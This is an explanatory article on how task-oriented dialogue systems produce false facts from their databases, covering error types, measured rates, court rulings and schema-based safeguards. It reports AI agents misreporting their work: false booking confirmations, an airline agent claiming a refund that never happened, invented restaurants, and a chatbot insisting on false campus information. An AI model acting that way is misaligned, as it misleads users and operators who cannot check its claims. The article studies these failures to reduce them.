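# Keeping language models to the ontology and database in task-oriented dialogue

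## How a task-oriented dialogue system answers from a database

A task-oriented dialogue system helps a person complete a specific task through conversation, such as finding a restaurant, changing a flight or returning an order. Early uses included flight reservations and bus timetables. The system has to answer from a database, whose contents determine whether an answer is right, while a chatbot for open-ended talk only has to keep the conversation going.

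Since about 2019, large language models have done more and more of the work in these systems. They write fluent replies whether or not any database record supports them. A hallucination is model output that neither the records nor the user's own words support. A false fact is any wrong statement about the records that reaches the user, whether it comes from a hallucination or another error, such as a faulty query.

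### Three restaurants

Labruna, Bonetta and Magnini (2026), in *Towards Detecting Inconsistencies in End-to-end Generated TODs*, use a database small enough to check by eye:

| Record | Restaurant | Food | Price | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | Taberna | Spanish | cheap | centre |
| R2 | Espana | Spanish | moderate | centre |
| R3 | Beirut | Lebanese | cheap | centre |

Each row is a record, a stored entry with all its values. Area, food and price are slots, attributes that each take a value, as in price = cheap. The ontology lists the domains, slots and permitted values that the system can talk about. For this table, it would hold one domain, restaurants, and perhaps three prices: cheap, moderate and expensive. The ontology can permit values that no record contains, such as expensive in this example.

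*MultiWOZ* (Budzianowski, Wen and colleagues, 2018) calls a slot informable if users can narrow a search with it (area, price range) and requestable if they can ask about it for a given place (a phone number).

A schema is a machine-readable description of a service's slots, value types and operations, often with a sentence explaining each. A restaurant schema might list a search operation that needs a kind of food, and a booking operation that needs a name, a time and a number of people. *Towards Scalable Multi-Domain Conversational Agents* (Rastogi, Zang and colleagues, 2019) uses the term "intents" for these operations. In its schema format, the system may not call an intent until it has a value for every required slot.

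The dialogue state, or belief state, is the set of slots and values the user has asked for so far. After "I'm looking for Spanish food", the state is food = Spanish. If the user then adds "something cheap", it becomes food = Spanish, price = cheap.

### One request through four steps

The classic design is a pipeline of separate modules. Take a user who wants cheap Spanish food.

First, the state tracker reads the conversation and writes food = Spanish, price = cheap. This step needs language understanding because "Somewhere Spanish that won't cost much" should give the same state.

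Ordinary code then turns the state into a query for every restaurant where food is Spanish and price is cheap. The database returns one record, Taberna. This step is deterministic, so if the records are correct and the result doesn't fit the request, either the state was wrong or the code translated it incorrectly.

Next, a policy module chooses an action. With one match, it can give the user Taberna's name and area or offer to book. If the user had asked only for Spanish food, two records would have matched, and asking about price would have made more sense.

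The last module writes the reply, such as "Taberna is a cheap Spanish restaurant in the centre." In many systems, it writes a delexicalised sentence, which has placeholders instead of values, and a program then fills in the values from the database record.

A system that covers several domains also has to detect which one the user means. In *Exploring Hallucinations in Task-oriented Dialogue Systems with Narrow Domains*, Pan, Cadamuro and Groh follow a request for a restaurant named Prezzo through such a pipeline and construct a plausible failure for each module. The domain detector picks hotels instead of restaurants. The tracker records the name as "Pizza Restaurant". The policy reports the area as east when the record has west. The response generator produces an apology for not finding Prezzo, even though it has been given the record.

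Those failures are illustrations, but Pan and colleagues also ran ChatGPT in each of the four roles, and human labellers found hallucinations in all four. In one of these cases, the user asked for the address of Kettle's Yard, a museum, and ChatGPT entered the museum's name as the value of the area slot.

*A Simple Language Model for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (Hosseini-Asl, McCann and colleagues, 2020) repeats the standard complaint about pipelines, which is that errors propagate. A module often receives only the previous module's output. If the tracker loses "Spanish", the system may recommend a restaurant that isn't Spanish, even if every later module works perfectly.

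### One model, or an agent with tools

Hosseini-Asl and colleagues replaced the modules with a single language model, SimpleTOD, which writes all the intermediate results as one continuous text. Write C for the conversation, B for the dialogue state, D for the database result, A for the actions and S for the reply. Each turn then runs as follows:

- B = model(C)
- D = lookup(B)
- A = model(C, B, D)
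- S = model(C, B, D, A)

The lookup still happens outside the model, and D holds little more than the number of matching rows. For the Taberna request, the model receives "one match" but not the restaurant's name, and writes a reply with placeholders.

ARDM, a slightly earlier system, did not use a dialogue state. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Alternating Recurrent Dialog Model with Large-scale Pre-trained Language Models*, trained it on conversations in which a short code before the system's turn gave the number of matches, such as "restaurant;3" for three matches. Querying the database still required search terms, which Wu and colleagues found with a simple pattern-matching rule on a small restaurant dataset.

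Later models could handle task-oriented dialogue from instructions alone. Hudeček and Dušek (2023), in *Are Large Language Models All You Need for Task-Oriented Dialogue?*, call an unmodified model three times per turn, first to identify the domain, then to identify changes to the state, and finally to write the reply with the state and database results in the prompt. The system has no separate policy module because the model selects the next action as it generates the reply.

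The shortest version goes further still and puts the whole table and the conversation into one prompt. With three restaurants that is easy. Matching, counting and choosing then all take place inside one act of generation, which leaves no state or query for a program to inspect. (The term "end-to-end" covers most of these designs, and authors use it loosely.)

An agent that calls tools makes the database query explicit again. Its prompt describes a set of operations, and at each step the model decides whether to call one or write to the user. *The Behavior Gap* (Baidya, Das and Gao, 2025) tested an agent that alternated between reasoning and acting, with tools such as FindRestaurants and BookRestaurant. In the running example, this agent would call FindRestaurants with food = Spanish and price = cheap, get back Taberna's record, and reply to the user. If the user agreed, it would call BookRestaurant.

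These tool descriptions closely resemble the older schemas. *The Convergence of Schema-Guided Dialogue Systems and the Model Context Protocol* (Schlapbach, 2026) matches an intent to a tool, and the intent's required slots to the tool's required parameters. The Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic introduced in 2024, is an open standard for connecting models to outside services.

A pipeline can also use tool calling. *clem:todd* (Chalamalasetti, Hakimov and Schlangen, 2025) describes one system built around a single tool-calling model and two built from separate modules. A fixed program sets the order of the modules in one of those two, and a language model sets it in the other. All three systems had to send their calls in the same strict format, and a malformed call ended the conversation.

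*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) simulates retail and airline services in which the agent reaches the database only through tool calls, and the user sees neither the calls nor their results. This matters for false facts because a user who is told that a booking is complete has only the agent's statement to go on.

### Six ways to get the answer wrong

Suppose again that the user wants a cheap Spanish restaurant, and that the only records are the three above.

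| Error | Example reply | What the records hold | Where it arises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented record | "Casa Lola serves cheap Spanish food." | No Casa Lola | Wording, especially after an empty or failed lookup |
| Real value, wrong record | "Taberna is Spanish and moderately priced." | "Moderate" belongs to Espana | Choosing the action, or wording |
| Wrong count | "Three restaurants serve Spanish food." | Two do | Wording, or a query without the food slot |
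| False "nothing found" | "There is no cheap Spanish restaurant." | Taberna matches | State tracking or query; sometimes wording |
| False confirmation | "I have booked Taberna for 19:00." | No booking | A booking call that failed or never happened, then wording |
| Answer to another request | "Beirut is cheap and serves Lebanese food." | All true | State tracking, choosing the action, or wording |

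Models seem to invent records mainly after a database lookup fails. In *When the Database Fails*, Alijanpour Shalmani, Rezvani Boroujeni and Yuan (2026) gave six small open-weight models a user's opening request and a staged database result, which was valid, empty, from the wrong domain, or an error message. The models invented venues and booking details after the three kinds of failure, while an automatic check flagged nothing after valid results. That check relied on text patterns and covered only opening turns, so it doesn't prove that a valid result prevents invention.

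A model can attach a real value to the wrong record only if it has at least two records to confuse. If it sees Taberna and Espana side by side, for example, it can swap their prices. Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, call the general pattern misattribution. They also sort agents' errors by step: planning on an unsupported premise, calling a tool with invented or misplaced arguments, and misreading a correct tool result, which is where a swapped price would usually belong.

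The wrong count comes from an example by Labruna and colleagues, in which a model said there were three Spanish restaurants. The whole table has three rows. The tracker may have lost "Spanish", so that the model correctly counted every row, or the model may have miscounted the two Spanish records. The reply alone isn't enough to tell which happened.

A false "nothing found" can also arise in two ways. The Prezzo apology is a wording error, since the record was there. But if the tracker wrongly writes price = expensive, the query comes back empty and the reply accurately reports the empty result. Grounding, which means tying each statement to a record, a tool result or something the user said, doesn't help much when the tool result comes from the wrong query.

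A false confirmation claims an action that didn't happen, so it can be detected by checking the record of bookings but not the restaurant table. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) describes an airline agent that reported an updated reservation and a $686 refund when the database contained neither. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) separately checks whether the agent reported retrieved data accurately and whether it carried out the actions it claimed, since an agent can pass either check and fail the other.

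### Invalid, false and unresponsive

The six errors fall into three classes, which differ in what a checker needs in order to catch them.

Output is invalid when it lies outside the ontology. For example, food = tapas is invalid if the list of permitted foods doesn't include tapas, and the museum's name is invalid in the area slot. A program can detect invalid output from the ontology without checking the database. It can also prevent such output, for instance by constrained decoding, which blocks any token that could not lead to a permitted output.

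Output is valid but false when it uses only permitted values but contradicts the database records. For example, "Taberna is moderately priced" uses a real name and a permitted price, but record R1 lists Taberna as cheap. A list of permitted values won't catch this error, so the checker has to look at the record. Statements are judged only against the records, so if Taberna raised its prices last week and nobody updated the database, "Taberna is cheap" still counts as correct.

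Output is true but unresponsive when the records support it but it doesn't answer what the user asked. The Beirut reply matches the table, so a checker would need the conversation to see the fault. Labruna and colleagues point out that repairing it takes two changes, Lebanese to Spanish and Beirut to Taberna. Making only the first would turn a true sentence into a false one. Offering Beirut is fine, however, if the database lacks what the user asked for and the system says so before suggesting an alternative.

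The invented record "Casa Lola" is invalid if the ontology lists every restaurant name. If names are an open slot, it is valid but false, and only a database lookup can show that it is false. Rastogi and colleagues leave some slots open because dates have no finite list and new film and song titles keep appearing.

A dialogue state represents the user's request rather than the database records, so it can't be false in this sense. It can be invalid, or it can represent the request incorrectly. The second fault is more troublesome because the query still runs without an error. For example, food = Lebanese is a valid value even if the user asked for another cuisine.

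### MultiWOZ and SGD

Two datasets supply most of the test conversations in this field. One is MultiWOZ, from Budzianowski and colleagues, which has 10,438 written conversations between people about visiting Cambridge. It covers seven domains: restaurants, hotels, attractions, trains, taxis, hospitals and police. One worker played a tourist with a set goal, and another played a clerk who entered the tourist's wishes in a web form. The form queried the database and also recorded the dialogue state. Some goals begin with a request that no record satisfies, so the clerk has to report that nothing matches and the tourist has to try something else. Later versions corrected errors in the labels, and experimenters often leave out the hospital and police domains.

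The Schema-Guided Dialogue dataset (SGD), from Rastogi and colleagues, covers 45 services in 20 domains, with over 16,000 conversations in its training set. Two programs generated an outline of each conversation, and crowd workers rephrased it, repeating the slot values exactly. Each service has its own schema, and services in the same domain may use different names for the same thing. Some services appear only in the test set, so a model has to work from schemas that were not in its training data.

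MultiWOZ comes with its database, so a tester can check any new reply against the full set of records. SGD doesn't include a database, so Hudeček and Dušek had to put the results stored with each conversation into their prompts instead of running queries. If a reply mentions a restaurant that the original conversation never retrieved, a tester has no record to check it against.

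## Estimating how often false facts occur and what they cost

A tester with the MultiWOZ database can look up every claim in a reply, but the user of a live system usually can't. *Are you a Good Assistant?* (Labruna, Brenna and colleagues, 2024) points out that someone who asks for a restaurant doesn't know what the database contains and so can't tell whether the answer is right.

That is the main reason to expect a false fact to do more harm here than in open-ended conversation. Users also tend to act on the answer at once, because they came to get something done. An error in one request can carry over into the next. If the user accepts a restaurant that doesn't fit and then asks for a taxi, the taxi will go to the wrong place.

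### When the user finds out

The argument is weaker where the user can easily discover the error, and some errors in the three-restaurant example are much easier to discover than others. The entries below come from reasoning about the example, not from measurements.

| Error | How the user is likely to find out | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|
| Answer to another request | From the reply, which mentions Lebanese food | One more turn |
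| Invented record | By looking up Casa Lola, or by going there | A few minutes, or a wasted trip |
| Real value, wrong record | From the menu or the bill | A higher price than expected, or a missed bargain |
| Wrong count | Probably never | Usually nothing |
| False "nothing found" | Probably never | The user misses a suitable restaurant, and the restaurant loses a customer |
| False confirmation | On arrival | No table, or no seat on the flight |

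Users' inability to see the database therefore matters most for false confirmations and false "nothing found" replies. A user who is told that nothing matches has no name or address to check and no reason to complain. A company that estimates its error rate from complaints will miss almost all false "nothing found" replies.

Users sometimes already know that a chatbot's answer is false. Cai, in *Navigating the ghosts in the machine* (2026), describes a Chinese student who corrected a chatbot's false information about a university campus. The chatbot insisted that it was right and promised the student 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. The student sued for the money but couldn't show that the false information had caused any actual harm.

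A wrong answer about a drug dose in open-ended conversation can do far more damage than a wrong answer about a restaurant. But in task-oriented dialogue, even a mundane, plausible error, such as a wrong price or departure time, can lead directly to a purchase or a journey.

Because some errors do much more harm than others, an overall error rate is a poor guide to the damage. A better estimate multiplies, for each kind of error, the number of conversations by the share with that error and by the average harm it does. Suppose a booking service handles 10,000 conversations a month. If 5% of them include an answer to the wrong request, 500 users have to repeat themselves. If 0.2% include a false confirmation, 20 people turn up without a booking. The false confirmations probably do more harm, although they are 25 times rarer.

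### ChatGPT in four roles

Pan and colleagues published some of the earliest error rates for language models in a pipeline. Their 2024 experiment tested ChatGPT in the four roles on 500 samples from MultiWOZ, 100 each about restaurants, hotels, trains, taxis and attractions. Each output received three human labels, and the majority label determined whether it contained a hallucination.

| Module | Hallucinated outputs, of 500 | Rate | Example |
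|---|---|---|---|
| Domain detector | 30 | 6.0% | Chose attractions when the user wanted a taxi to a museum |
| State tracker | 85 | 17.0% | Put a museum's name in the area slot |
| Policy (choice of action) | 144 | 28.8% | Recommended Middle Eastern food when no restaurant matched |
| Reply generator | 88 | 17.6% | Offered guesthouses with free wifi when it should have asked which area the user wanted |

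With 500 outputs per module, chance could shift these rates by about two percentage points for the domain detector and four for the policy. Pan and colleagues suggest that the policy did worst because it has the most input to process: the instructions, the conversation, the state and the database result. That is plausible, but they didn't test it by varying the inputs.

If the errors in the four modules were independent, the share of turns with no hallucination at all would be:

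0.94 × 0.83 × 0.712 × 0.824 ≈ 0.46

So about 46% of turns would be free of these errors. This figure is an illustration, not a measured result. With the same four rates, the share could be as high as 71% if the errors always fell on the same turns, or as low as 31% if no two fell on the same turn.

A real pipeline could also do worse than the separate rates suggest. Each module in the experiment took its input from the dataset rather than from the previous module, so a wrong state never reached the policy. However, many of these hallucinations would not become false facts. For example, if a user wants a taxi and gets a description of the museum, the description is unhelpful but may be true.

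### Llama-3 with 70 restaurants in its prompt

Labruna and colleagues measured whole conversations instead of modules. They put 70 restaurant records, drawn at random from the 110 in MultiWOZ, into the prompt of Llama-3 8B, a small open-weight model. The model had to match records to the customer's requests itself, without a database query. A second copy of Llama-3 played the customer, following MultiWOZ instructions originally written for people.

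A reply counted as correct only if it neither contradicted the records nor added anything they didn't contain. In one example, the records listed the River Bar Steakhouse and Grill as modern European and a restaurant called Two Two as French. When the user asked for British food, Llama-3 offered the River Bar and said it served a mix of British and modern European dishes, which contradicted the record. When the user asked about the north of the city, Llama-3 offered Two Two as a British restaurant with "classic comfort food and seasonal specials". That reply contradicted the record on cuisine and also invented the menu details.

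GPT-4o, a stronger model, judged 262 of the conversations. The percentages of correct turns below are out of the 656 turns in those conversations that referred to the database.

| Conversations | Number | Correct turns | Fully correct conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 262 | 26.35% | 8.78% |
| Booking succeeded in the original | 196 | 28.59% | 11.29% |
| No booking in the original | 66 | 19.62% | 0.5% |
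| Three turns or fewer | 187 | 29.02% | 11.23% |
| Four turns or more | 75 | 22.80% | 3.17% |

The 0.5% can't be exact, because one conversation out of 66 is already 1.5%, but the gap is still large. Labruna and colleagues attribute it to the model's tendency to invent restaurants when none in its prompt is suitable. Later experiments with failed lookups found the same weakness. Some of these restaurants may exist in Cambridge, but the system had no record of them and could not have booked a table.

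Long conversations also did worse per turn, not just overall. Labruna and colleagues suspect that the model had trouble keeping track of earlier turns. These figures don't rule out another explanation, that difficult requests led to both longer conversations and more errors.

The standard was strict, since a reply with the right restaurant, price and area would fail if it also made an unsupported remark about the menu, such as praising the seasonal specials. Llama-3's replies averaged about 125 tokens (words or parts of words), which left plenty of room for such remarks. The 26.35% is therefore a fair measure of how often the model kept to its records, but it probably overstates how often a customer would have been harmed.

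### Whether the judge was right

These percentages depend on GPT-4o's judgment, and its first attempt was poor. Labruna and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. They began with 60 conversations between people and Llama-3, half in Italian and half in English, with only 10 records in the prompt. GPT-4o labeled those moderately well, so they used it on the larger set, where they compared its labels with their own on 30 conversations.

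| Comparison | Kappa: contradicts the records | Kappa: adds to the records |
|---|---|---|
| Two people, 10 records | 0.71 Italian, 0.65 English | 0.79 Italian, 0.59 English |
| GPT-4o and people, 10 records | 0.60 Italian, 0.58 English | 0.58 Italian, 0.39 English |
| GPT-4o and people, 70 records, whole conversation at once | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o and people, 70 records, one turn at a time | 0.68 | 0.49 |

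GPT-4o agreed with people hardly more than chance would predict when it had to read 70 records and a whole conversation. Labruna and colleagues then showed it a single exchange at a time. They first asked whether the reply referred to the database and, if it did, asked about contradictions and additions in separate prompts. Agreement rose to 0.68 and 0.49. They also reworked the prompts extensively, so splitting up the conversations may not explain all of the improvement.

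The unreliable judge labeled 38.59% of turns across the full set of 1,311 conversations as adding nothing to the records. The better method gave nearly the same average, 38.26%, on its 262 conversations, even though the first judge was close to guessing about individual turns. Anyone who uses a model as a judge therefore has to compare its labels with human ones turn by turn, because a plausible average is very weak evidence that the individual labels are correct.

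### What has changed since 2024

The rates from these two experiments should not be applied to a model from 2026. Pan and colleagues tested an early ChatGPT, and the other experiment used Llama-3 8B, which was small even in 2024.

More recent evidence suggests that these errors persist, but the setups differ too much to extend the 2024 figures. In a 2026 experiment by Alijanpour Shalmani and colleagues, small models invented venues after failed lookups. The News International's *Your AI shopping assistant may be quoting prices stores never posted* (2026) reports on research suggesting that chatbots fill gaps in price information with confident answers. A shopping chatbot may have no access to the store's database, so this does not test a system that does. As with the failed lookups, though, the model lacks a value and supplies one anyway.

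A team building a task-oriented dialogue system has to measure how often false facts occur with its own model and records. The older experiments are still useful for their counting methods and for locating the errors, which occurred in the choice of action, in requests that matched no record, and in long conversations.

### How small rates add up

Even a low rate of false facts per reply can affect many conversations. If each reply has probability p of containing a false fact, and errors are independent, the chance that at least one of n replies contains one is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For eight replies at a rate of 2%, that is 1 − 0.98⁸, or about 15%.

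| False facts per reply | Conversations affected, 8 replies | Conversations affected, 20 replies |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.5% | 3.9% | 9.5% |
| 1% | 7.7% | 18.2% |
| 2% | 14.9% | 33.2% |
| 5% | 33.7% | 64.2% |

To keep false facts out of more than 99% of eight-reply conversations, a system must make such an error in no more than about one reply in 800. A tester would need to see roughly 2,400 replies in a row without an error to be 95% confident that the system meets that rate.

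Errors are unlikely to be independent, because a wrong dialogue state can spoil several replies in a row. The same number of errors then affects fewer conversations. At an average error rate of 2% per reply, the share of eight-reply conversations with an error could range from 2%, if every reply in an affected conversation is wrong, to 16%, if no conversation has more than one error. The 15% estimate, which assumes independence, is therefore close to the upper limit.

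Labruna and colleagues' data allow a rough check of whether errors are independent. Their conversations averaged 2.5 turns that referred to the database, and 26.35% of turns were correct. If errors were independent, about 4% of conversations of that length would be fully correct, but the figure from the GPT-4o evaluation was 8.78%. The difference could come from errors clustering in some conversations, or from variation in the number of such turns, since a conversation with only one has a 26% chance of being fully correct.

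The number of users matters as much as the number of replies. Bastian (2026) points out in The Decoder that even 91% accuracy in Google's AI-generated search summaries means millions of wrong answers. Traffic is also growing. Adobe expects AI-assisted visits to US retail sites to be 130% higher in the 2026 holiday season than a year earlier, according to The News International.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

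The best-known legal case about a false answer from a company's chatbot involved Air Canada. On 11 November 2022, the day Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, Moffatt went to the airline's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that Moffatt could travel first and claim the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Air Canada's policy did not allow claims after travel.

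Moffatt booked that day, flew the next, and later bought a return ticket on the same understanding. Air Canada refused the refund. In February 2023 one of its representatives admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but noted that the reply had linked to the correct policy.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal treated this as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it made the statement negligently, that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement, and that this reliance caused a loss. The tribunal accepted all five points and ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages and the rest in interest and fees.

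Air Canada had argued that it wasn't liable for what its agents or representatives said, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website. It also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. The case suggests that a false fact can do harm even when it is easy to check. The chatbot's message linked to the correct policy, but Moffatt had no reason to doubt what the message said.

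The case is weaker evidence about databases and language models than its fame might suggest. The false statement concerned a policy, not a record, so a perfect search of flights, fares and bookings would not have exposed it unless the system could also look up the refund rules. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, and the conversation took place before ChatGPT's release, so a person may have written the misleading sentence in advance.

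### Rulings since Moffatt

A German case from 2026 involves a system much closer to those discussed here. Aesthetify, a company offering cosmetic treatments, had a chatbot that answered patients' questions and booked appointments. In April 2025 someone asked it whether the company's two managing directors, known publicly as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick, were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. The chatbot said yes, and over three questions it gave them three specialist titles. The directors held none of them, and two of the titles don't exist. Each answer ended with an offer to book an appointment.

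A consumer association sued, and the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ruled in its favour on 12 May 2026. According to the full judgment, which Verbraucherzentrale NRW published, the company's website had never described the two men as specialists. Aesthetify said its contractor had given the chatbot only the company's own web pages and FAQs. The court still held the company responsible because it had deployed the chatbot and could control its answers.

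The repair counted against Aesthetify. After the complaint, it had an instruction added to the prompt for neutral answers about specialist titles, and a filter that blocked the German word for "specialist". Since this had been easy, the court reasoned, the company could have done it before launch. The question was an obvious one for patients to ask. (The filter is a crude remedy, since the website had also advertised doctors who really did hold specialist titles, and a blocked word can't appear in a true answer either. A staff record with a field for the title would have let the system tell them apart.)

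The court also rejected Aesthetify's argument that people know chatbots make mistakes and check what they say. It thought many consumers place particular trust in a computer's answer because they believe machines make fewer mistakes than people. It cited no measurements for this, but observed that a company would hardly have installed a chatbot if it expected customers to distrust it. The court left open whether leading questions from a user would change the result, and it allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice.

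Two other German courts dealt with false statements about people and companies outside the conversation. LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, held Google directly liable for AI-generated search summaries that wrongly linked two publishers to scams. The court treated the summaries as Google's own content and, Bastian reports, rejected the argument that users should check the results themselves. The regional court in Aachen later issued an interim injunction over Google's AI Mode. Pfitzer (2026) explains in *Google haftet für den KI-Modus* that the system had attributed another professor's criminal conviction and employment disputes to a doctor. In database terms, this was a real value attached to the wrong record, and it did far more damage than giving one restaurant's price for another would.

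The Chinese student lost. According to Cai, the Hangzhou Internet Court held that an AI is not a legal person and that its promise of compensation didn't bind the provider. Liability required fault, and the court found none, given the provider's warnings and its safeguards against hallucination. The claim would probably have failed the Canadian test in *Moffatt* too, because the student had not relied on the false answer and had lost nothing. The ruling differs more substantially from Hamm in the weight it gave to warnings and safeguards. In Hamm, the company was liable for its own commercial statements even if it had supplied only correct data.

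There is less law on this elsewhere. The law firm DLA Piper knew of no comparable US decision as of June 2026 (*The emerging common law of chatbots*, 2026). A 2025 California law, AB 316, stops defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously, though they can still dispute causation and foreseeability. Durman, Manavhela and Maphupha write in *An SA perspective on AI chatbots and corporate liability* (2026) that no reported South African case had tested the question by October 2026 and that *Moffatt* isn't binding there.

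The sums that customers recover can be small. In Switzerland, the telecoms provider GoMo had to repay 44 francs after its chatbot led to a wrong bill, according to Bilanz's *Hilfe, falsche Info vom Chatbot! Wer jetzt haftet* (2026). The dispute took weeks, which probably cost both sides more than the refund. Aesthetify had to pay the consumer association €260 plus interest, on top of the legal costs, but each further culpable violation could bring a fine of up to €250,000.

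False facts can also cost the business money. *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, a post from a law journal at Syracuse University, discusses a British shop whose chatbot offered a customer 80% off, after which the customer ordered more than £8,000 of goods. The story comes from a single anonymous Reddit post from February 2026, so it is weak evidence that the sale took place, but it illustrates a false fact that the user has an incentive not to question.

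## Writing the specification that the model is held to

A program could have rejected the British shop's 80% discount only if someone had first written down which discounts the shop allowed. In a restaurant system too, the designer has to list the values each slot may take, the operations the system may carry out, and the allowed order of those operations before a program can restrict what the model writes.

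### A schema for three restaurants

A small schema for Taberna, Espana and Beirut might look like this:

```
service: restaurants

slots:
  food       closed list: spanish, lebanese, any, not_in_list
  price      closed list: cheap, moderate, expensive, any
             synonyms: "low budget", "inexpensive" = cheap
  area       closed list: centre, north, south, east, west, any
  name       open; must match a record
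  people     whole number, 1 to 8
  time       open; a time of day
  reference  only book_restaurant can set this

operations:
  find_restaurants   needs food; may use price and area
  book_restaurant    needs name, people and time

order:
  find_restaurants comes before book_restaurant
  the user confirms name, people and time before book_restaurant
  the system may say "booked" only once reference has a value
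```

Open slots such as name and time have no fixed list of values to check against, so the schema gives a type or requires a matching database record. Synonyms let the program treat "low budget" as a request for cheap food rather than an unknown price.

"Any" is different from an empty slot. If price is "any", the user has said that the price doesn't matter, so the system leaves it out of the query and stops asking about it. The system may still ask about price when the slot is empty.

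The entry "not_in_list" matters most when a program enforces the list. Suppose the user wants Turkish food but the program accepts only Spanish and Lebanese. The model then has to pick one of those or leave the slot empty, and either way the query does not match the request. With "not_in_list", ordinary code can tell the user that the system has no Turkish restaurants.

The last two lines under "order" are there to prevent false confirmations. They do that only if something other than the model checks them.

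### The schema as part of the prompt

The easiest way to use a schema is to show it to the model. *SGP-TOD* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2023) does this with off-the-shelf models and no training. On each turn, the model first reads the conversation and the list of slots. The list gives every value for a closed slot, such as "dont care", cheap, moderate and expensive for price. It has no entry for a request outside those values. Open slots have a few examples followed by "etc.". The model then writes the dialogue state as a query in SQL, the standard language for querying databases, and ordinary code runs it.

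The model then receives the result together with a "policy skeleton" of 10 to 20 template turns. Each template pairs a typical request or database result with an action and a reply. For example, if one restaurant matches, the reply in the template recommends it by name. The model chooses an action and writes a reply with placeholders, which code fills in.

On MultiWOZ, Zhang and colleagues measured Success, a score for whether the system answered the user's requests for details. ChatGPT scored 54.7% when given the schema and 24.5% when given sample turns from real conversations. Hudeček and Dušek's prompts, which described the slots but had no policy skeleton, had reached 15.0%. GPT-3.5 did better than ChatGPT, scoring 72.5%, not far below the 78.0% of a system trained on more than 8,000 conversations. Removing the skeleton lowered GPT-3.5's score by about 15 points, and removing the slot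 lists lowered it by about 17.

A written schema helps a model a great deal, but the model can still ignore it. SGP-TOD has no step that rejects price = bargain or detects when the model skips part of the skeleton. *Building Task Bots with Self-learning for Enhanced Adaptability, Extensibility, and Factuality* (2025), a later thesis that presents the same system, acknowledges that such bots still produce hallucinated replies. The Success metric doesn't count those replies directly, so the gains above are in usefulness more than in truthfulness.

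### The same rules, kept outside the model

The order of steps seems to be especially hard for a prompted model. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Guideline Compliance in Task-Oriented Dialogue*, used ABCD, a dataset of over 10,000 customer-service conversations whose human agents had written guidelines. Their system stores the permitted orders as a Markov chain, a table that gives the probability of each next action given the last one. A model trained on the conversations proposes several next actions, and the system picks the one with the highest value of

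α × log P(action, according to the model) + (1 − α) × log P(action, according to the chain)

where α sets how much weight the model gets. An action that never follows the current one has probability zero in the chain. Its logarithm is minus infinity, so the formula rules it out however much the model favours it.

This system scored 0.748 on a measure of getting both the action and its values right. Another system that was also trained on the conversations but had no chain scored 0.527, and GPT-4 with only a prompt scored 0.159. The comparison with the other trained system is more informative, because the gap to GPT-4 reflects both the chain and the training.

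*POLICYGUIDE* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) reports a cleaner test, which turned each company policy in τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, into a graph of steps. In one condition, the agent (GPT 5.4) had the graph in its prompt. In another, a second copy of GPT 5.4 compared the conversation with the graph before each reply and told the agent which step was missing, while code stored the position in the graph. The table gives the share of tasks that the agent solved in all four attempts.

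| Condition | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| No graph, no verifier | 46.0% | 57.5% | 25.0% |
| Graph in the agent's own prompt | 48.0% | 35.0% | 32.5% |
| Outside verifier with the plain policy text | 52.0% | 57.5% | 35.0% |
| Outside verifier with the graph | 62.0% | 72.5% | 67.5% |

In retail, putting the graph in the agent's prompt reduced the number of tasks it solved reliably from 23 to 14 out of 40, while giving the graph to the verifier instead raised the number to 29. These samples are small, though, and on the full set of 114 retail tasks the verifier improved the result only from 59.6% to 61.4%. The telecom gain held up, with the result rising from 19.3% to 61.4%. This difference is consistent with how often the policies prescribe an order of steps. Kang and colleagues found that 54% of the telecom requirements do so, compared with under 5% in the other two domains,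 which leaves a graph little to enforce there.

Even this system doesn't enforce its rules completely. The verifier is a language model. Code blocks the first unauthorised change to an account after each user message, but if the agent immediately repeats the call despite the correction, the call goes through.

### Models that only issue commands

A stricter design gives the model so few things to write that code can check each one. Rasa, a chatbot software company, uses this approach in its CALM system, which *Task-Oriented Dialogue with In-Context Learning* (Bocklisch, Werkmeister and colleagues, 2024) describes. The developer writes a "flow" for each task. The flow for a money transfer lists three steps: collect the recipient, collect the amount, start the transfer. The developer also gives each slot a type and writes the questions the system asks.

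The model takes the conversation and the flows as input and outputs only commands. There are seven: start a flow, cancel a flow, set a slot, ask the user to clarify, hand over to a person, answer from a knowledge base, and make small talk.

| User's message | The model's commands |
|---|---|
| "I want to transfer $55 to John" | StartFlow(transfer_money), SetSlot(recipient, John), SetSlot(amount, 55) |
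| "Actually I meant $45. Also what's my balance?" | SetSlot(amount, 45), StartFlow(check_balance) |
| "card" | Clarify(freeze_card, unfreeze_card, cancel_card) |

Code validates the commands, updates the slots and runs the flow until it needs more input from the user. A longer version of the transfer flow checks the balance, asks for confirmation, and announces success only if the transfer went through. The model has no command for "the transfer is complete", so it can't announce success itself. It can still misread the user and set the amount to 45 when it should be 55. The type check won't catch this error because both values are numbers.

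Two optional features weaken the guarantee. CALM can have a model rephrase the prepared replies to sound more natural, but Bocklisch and colleagues warn that the new wording may not keep the exact meaning. The knowledge-base command can also pass documents to a model that writes its own answer.

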